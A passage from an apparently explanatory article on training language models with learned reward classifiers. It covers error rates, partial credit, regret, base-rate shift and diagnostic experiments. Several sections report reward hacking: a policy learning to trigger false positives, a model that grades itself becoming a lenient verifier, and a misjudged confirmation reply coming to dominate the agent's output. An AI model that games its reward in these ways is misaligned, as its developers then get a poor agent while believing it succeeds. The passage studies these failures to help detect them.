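| True reward | 100% | 0% | 200 | 3,800 |
| Good classifier | 95% | 5% | 2,400 | 4,500 |
| Strict classifier | 30% | 0% | 365 | 12,600 |

With very large groups, a policy learns faster from a classifier that misses 70% of successes than from one that accepts 5% of failures. With groups of eight, it learns faster from the second classifier, because learning speed is then nearly proportional to J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

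In groups of eight, the good classifier comes close to the true reward, but only on average. About one group in 1,250 has mixed rewards with the true reward, compared with about a third of groups with the classifier. The classifier's mixed groups almost always result from a false positive, so random updates far outnumber the useful ones. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, in which chance changes how common a gene is. The randomness shrinks only with the square root of the group size.

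### Partial credit from a learned reward

These calculations treat both rewards as yes or no, but a learned reward can also give partial credit, which lets an agent improve before it first succeeds.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of short video clips, each showing an agent playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. On eight robot tasks, they generated 1,400 comparisons automatically from the true reward. Agents trained on the resulting reward model did slightly better overall than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent got useful feedback earlier.

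People's judgements sometimes helped even more. In the racing game Enduro, the agent has to pass other cars, which it seldom does by random exploration. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons outscored the one trained on the game's own reward. In Ant, a walking task, human comparisons worked better than automatic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* attributes such results to people shaping the reward better than whoever wrote the original one.

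Agents trained on the learned reward did not always outperform those trained on the true reward. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on automatic comparisons never matched those trained on the true reward, and in Qbert the agent trained on human comparisons failed to finish the first level. Each robot result with human comparisons also comes from a single run.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested partial credit on language models that almost never succeeded at first. In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quote. The sparse reward was given only for the exact words, while the dense reward measured how many edits separated the reply from the quote. The other task was a single competition mathematics problem. The sparse reward checked the final answer, while the dense reward came from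 a language model that checked the solution for five key steps.

| Task | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10% | Nearly 50% |
| Mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 92% |
| Same problem, after training against the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sparse reward was enough for Qwen2-7B, which made no progress for about 40 steps but then rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quote. Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.3% and reached only 0.7%.

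Dense rewards had limits too. In the last row of the table, the model's average reward climbed to about 0.6 as it relearned intermediate steps, but it never reached the right answer. For a version of Qwen3-1.7B that already produced the quote 14% of the time, the dense reward led to fewer exact matches than the sparse one, probably because near misses received almost as much reward. The mathematics experiment also used the same problem for training and testing, with a list of steps written for that problem. A classifier trained on 200 positive examples would rarely give partial credit as reliably as that list.

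A true reward can also offer partial credit if the checking has several stages. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets its specification. With a staged reward from the checker, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. That figure includes partial credit, so it is not the share of programs that passed every stage.

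### When an error in the reward helps

Partial credit can also hold an agent back, even when the better replies always earn more. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why, using a simple policy that keeps a separate score for each reply and turns the scores into probabilities. Under policy-gradient training, a reply's score changes at a rate of

probability of the reply × (its reward − average reward)

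Suppose the contradiction-spotting assistant names the conflict in 0.1% of its replies and expresses vague doubt in 10%. Naming the conflict earns 1, vague doubt earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.051. The score for vague doubt then rises at a rate of 0.045, about 47 times faster than the score for naming the conflict, which rises at 0.00095. As a result, vague doubt comes to dominate the replies even though it earns half as much.

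Once nearly every reply expresses vague doubt, the average reward is close to 0.5 and the policy barely changes. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best reply is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre reply the lowest possible reward would be inaccurate, since the reply is half right, but it would speed up learning because the policy would move straight towards the best reply.

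This proof assumes that changing the probability of one reply affects the others only by keeping the total at one. If learning to express doubt also makes the assistant more likely to name the conflict, rewarding doubt need not hinder this learning. But if the two behaviours require opposite changes to the parameters, the assistant may never learn to name the conflict.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two formatting requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the model trained with half points sometimes learned only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included some unequal pairs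 that the model learned quickly with half points but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward.

Shang and colleagues also find that reward errors on very improbable replies hardly change the policy within a fixed training time, and they call such errors benign. If the assistant almost never names a conflict, then a classifier that rejects every success will produce nearly the same agent as a true reward that accepts them all. Replacing the classifier with the true reward would therefore make little visible difference until something else made successes more common.

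### Combining a strict checker with a reward model

In practice, a rule-based checker also misses some successes. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared checkers and a reward model on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Best rule-based checker | 68% | 0% | 0.68 |
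| Reward model, low cut-off | 92% | 46% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, high cut-off | 62% | 18% | 0.44 |

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the best checker, with the reward model, and with HERO, a combination of the two. Before reinforcement learning, the base model averaged 48.2% accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training problems | Checker | Reward model | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
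| Hard to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |

The checker was the better training reward when it could recognise correct answers. On the hard-to-check problems, training with it left the model slightly worse than before.

HERO uses the checker to place each answer in a high or low reward band, and the reward model's score to set the answer's position within that band. With narrow bands, an answer that the checker rejects cannot get a higher reward than one it accepts. Answers also receive graded rewards when the checker rejects the whole group. Grading rejected answers seems to have been more useful than grading accepted ones. With graded rewards for rejected answers and a flat reward for accepted ones, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on these benchmarks.

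The bands offer less protection when all the answers in a group fail. GRPO magnifies even tiny differences within the low band, so the reward model's scores alone determine which failures it reinforces. Developers of the contradiction-spotting assistant could reduce this risk by giving such groups less weight than groups with a confirmed success.

### Why low error can still mean high regret

A reward model may make very few errors on a test set and still produce a poor agent. The test set contains replies from the old agent, but training moves the new agent towards whatever the reward model scores highest. Regret measures the lost reward as the gap between the true reward the trained agent earns and the most it could have earned.

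Suppose the assistant names the contradiction in 2% of its replies, and the classifier scores these 0.7. Another 0.1% of replies merely repeat all the user's requirements and ask for confirmation, and the classifier wrongly scores these 1. It scores all other replies 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier is 99.9% accurate. If developers use its scores as the reward, with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy names the contradiction in 49% of replies and asks for confirmation in another 49%. If they halve β, these shares become 5% and 95%.

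No matter how rarely the confirming reply appears in the test set, it will dominate the agent's output if the penalty is weak enough. So no test error above zero, however small, guarantees a good agent. A stronger penalty limits the harm, but it also limits how much the agent can learn.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels of the same kind may not solve the problem. A reward model usually cannot represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the replies in its dataset. Once the agent writes different replies, another approximation would fit them better. The agent may therefore fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

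One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to replies that the current agent is more likely to write than the old agent was. Each reply's weight is its probability under the current agent divided by its probability under the old agent. For a pair of replies, the weight is the product of the two ratios. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, agents trained this way did better than agents trained by standard methods, without any new labels.

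If the assistant's success rate had risen from 2% to 50%, an average positive example would get a weight of 25 and an average negative one a weight of 0.51. The ratio of these weights is 49 to 1, the same as in the correction that balances the classes. The method cannot help with kinds of reply that are missing from the old data, and very large weights make the estimates noisy.

Reward errors do not always do serious damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. Its experiments compare verifiers by how often they agree with a stronger one, but do not examine how different errors affect the outcome. The classifier in the example above would also score well on agreement, matching a perfect judge 99.9% of the time.

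### How the base rate shifts as the agent improves

A classifier trained on the original 10,000 episodes has learned that 2% of episodes are positive. If the assistant's success rate rises to 50%, the classifier will still assign a 2% probability of success to a reply that offers no evidence either way, when it should now assign 50%.

With hard labels and d = 2, the cut-off that made the fewest errors at the old base rate accepts only 17% of successes. Once successes have become common, the best cut-off for the new base rate would accept 84%, but an outdated classifier still uses the old one.

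If positives still look like the old positives and negatives like the old negatives, developers can correct the classifier by adding the change in log-odds to its scores, which is 3.9 in this case. They can estimate the new success rate from the share of replies that the classifier accepts:

success rate = (share accepted − FPR)/J

With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5%, an acceptance rate of 24.5% would mean that 30% of the replies are successes. But if the assistant has learned to trigger false positives, the acceptance rate also rises, and a calculation that still assumes a 5% FPR makes the rise in false positives look like a rise in successes.

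Replies within each class usually change as the agent improves. Once it stops making obvious mistakes, its remaining failures look more like successes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The same verifier wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

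New labels help only if they contain new information. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a fixed judge agreed less and less with an outside panel as the model it was judging changed. When the researchers updated the judge on current samples that it had labelled itself, agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds of training.

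A model that shares its parameters with its verifier can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that simple training of this kind lowered a model's score on an instruction-following benchmark by about 19 points in 400 steps.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging case. In each training run, a language-model judge scored 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, and the researchers compared the scores with an answer key. The judge's probabilities stayed accurate as the model changed, and its average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. A learned reward can therefore stay accurate when the policy changes, but developers have to check whether theirs did.

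A true reward has no prior to update, and it regains a clear advantage late in training, when failures become the rare class. In very large groups, raising the success rate from 50% to 99.9% takes 260 units of time with the good classifier from the first table and 63 with the true reward. The classifier is slower because the successes it wrongly rejects come to outnumber real failures, and they slow learning as false positives did at the start.

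### Relearning failures

Updating a reward model with new labels as an agent learns risks producing a model that works for that agent but not for a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models alongside agents in simulated environments, then froze each reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the new agent does badly even though the original did well.

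In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of labels. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. They attribute this to the more skilled agent supplying mostly good behaviour for labelling. The reward model is then trained on few of the mistakes that a new agent makes and cannot guide it past them. They did not find this effect in their simpler grid-like environments, so it may depend on the task.

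In one of those simpler environments, the agent earned rewards for staying in an inner room. With a single reward model, many new agents did much worse than the original ones. The reward model had little training data from the outer room and sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Averaging five reward models made such scores less extreme, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one.

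Christiano and colleagues had seen the opposite problem in 2017, when they trained reward models only on comparisons from early in training. In the game Pong, this sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. A reward model may fail to guide an agent that is much more or less skilled than those that produced most of its training data. Developers of the contradiction-spotting assistant should therefore keep the old labels when they add labels from new replies, especially if they may later restart training from the original model.

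### Training the same agent on both rewards

When an agent fails to learn, its training curve alone may not show whether the cause is the reward or a shortage of successes. Developers can find out by training two copies of the agent, one with the learned reward and one with the true reward, while keeping the prompts, group size, penalty, number of steps and everything else the same. They then score both copies with the true reward on prompts that neither has seen.

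| Learned reward | True reward | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent improves | Agent improves | Both rewards carry enough signal | Use the cheaper one and keep checking it |
| Agent fails | Agent improves | The classifier misses the behaviour or rewards something else | Repair the classifier or use the true reward |
| Agent improves | Agent fails | Successes are too rare, and the learned reward gives useful partial credit | Start with the learned reward, then switch |
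| Agent fails | Agent fails | The agent may almost never show the behaviour | Try easier tasks, hints or worked examples |

If both copies fail, the classifier may still be faulty. The result on benign errors implies that a blind classifier and a perfect one produce similar results when successes are rare enough, so developers should repeat the comparison after making successes more common. In a verdict task, they should also judge both copies by J, because an agent that always gives the common answer can earn a high true reward.

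Short runs can put an agent in the wrong row. With the true reward, the program-writing agent of Sun and colleagues went through about 450 steps with almost no full successes before it suddenly learned. Learned rewards can instead help at first and do harm later. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak verifier reached its best score on an independent medical benchmark, 0.293, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, while a model trained with a stronger verifier was still getting better and reached 0.316.

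Egashira and colleagues plot the training reward and the true reward together, which makes it easier to spot when the training reward stays high while the true reward stalls or falls.

Training the copy that uses the true reward can be expensive. If people provide the reward, 200 training steps with 50 groups of eight responses per step would require 80,000 judgements. Developers may have to use a stronger judge model instead and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

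Scoring a fixed set of replies with the reward model takes much less compute than training with it, but the results may not predict how training will turn out. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the outcomes with the reward models' ranking accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4, even after they adjusted the accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless.

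A reward model's measured accuracy depends partly on which replies the test contains. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on the agent's replies and another only on replies from a public dataset. The first ranked 66% of pairs correctly on the agent's replies and 63% on the public dataset, while the second ranked 59% and 76% correctly. The second model would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark built from the public dataset, although it produced only half as much reward variance as the first on the agent's replies.

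The most useful measurements therefore come from the current agent's own attempts. To find enough positives, developers can collect 10,000 of its replies and label the 200 with the highest scores, plus a random 500 of the other 9,800. Each positive in the random sample represents 19.6 replies. With the classifier at d = 1 and a success rate of 2%, developers would find about 27 positives among the top 200 and nine in the random sample, which implies about 203 positives in total. If the classifier accepts only the top 200, its TPR is 13% and its FPR is 1.8%. Because the estimate depends on only nine positives from the random sample, the TPR could easily be from 10% to 19%.

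Developers should also measure how much the reward varies between attempts at the same prompt, and how much of that variation reflects real success. For a yes-or-no reward, the share is

J² × s(1 − s) / [q(1 − q)]

where s is the success rate and q is the share of replies that the classifier accepts. For the good classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the share is 81% at a success rate of 50%, 25% at 2%, and only 0.17% at 0.01%. A reward with almost no variance gives the agent little to learn from. If the variance is high but the share is tiny, the agent gets plenty of updates, but nearly all of them follow the classifier's mistakes.
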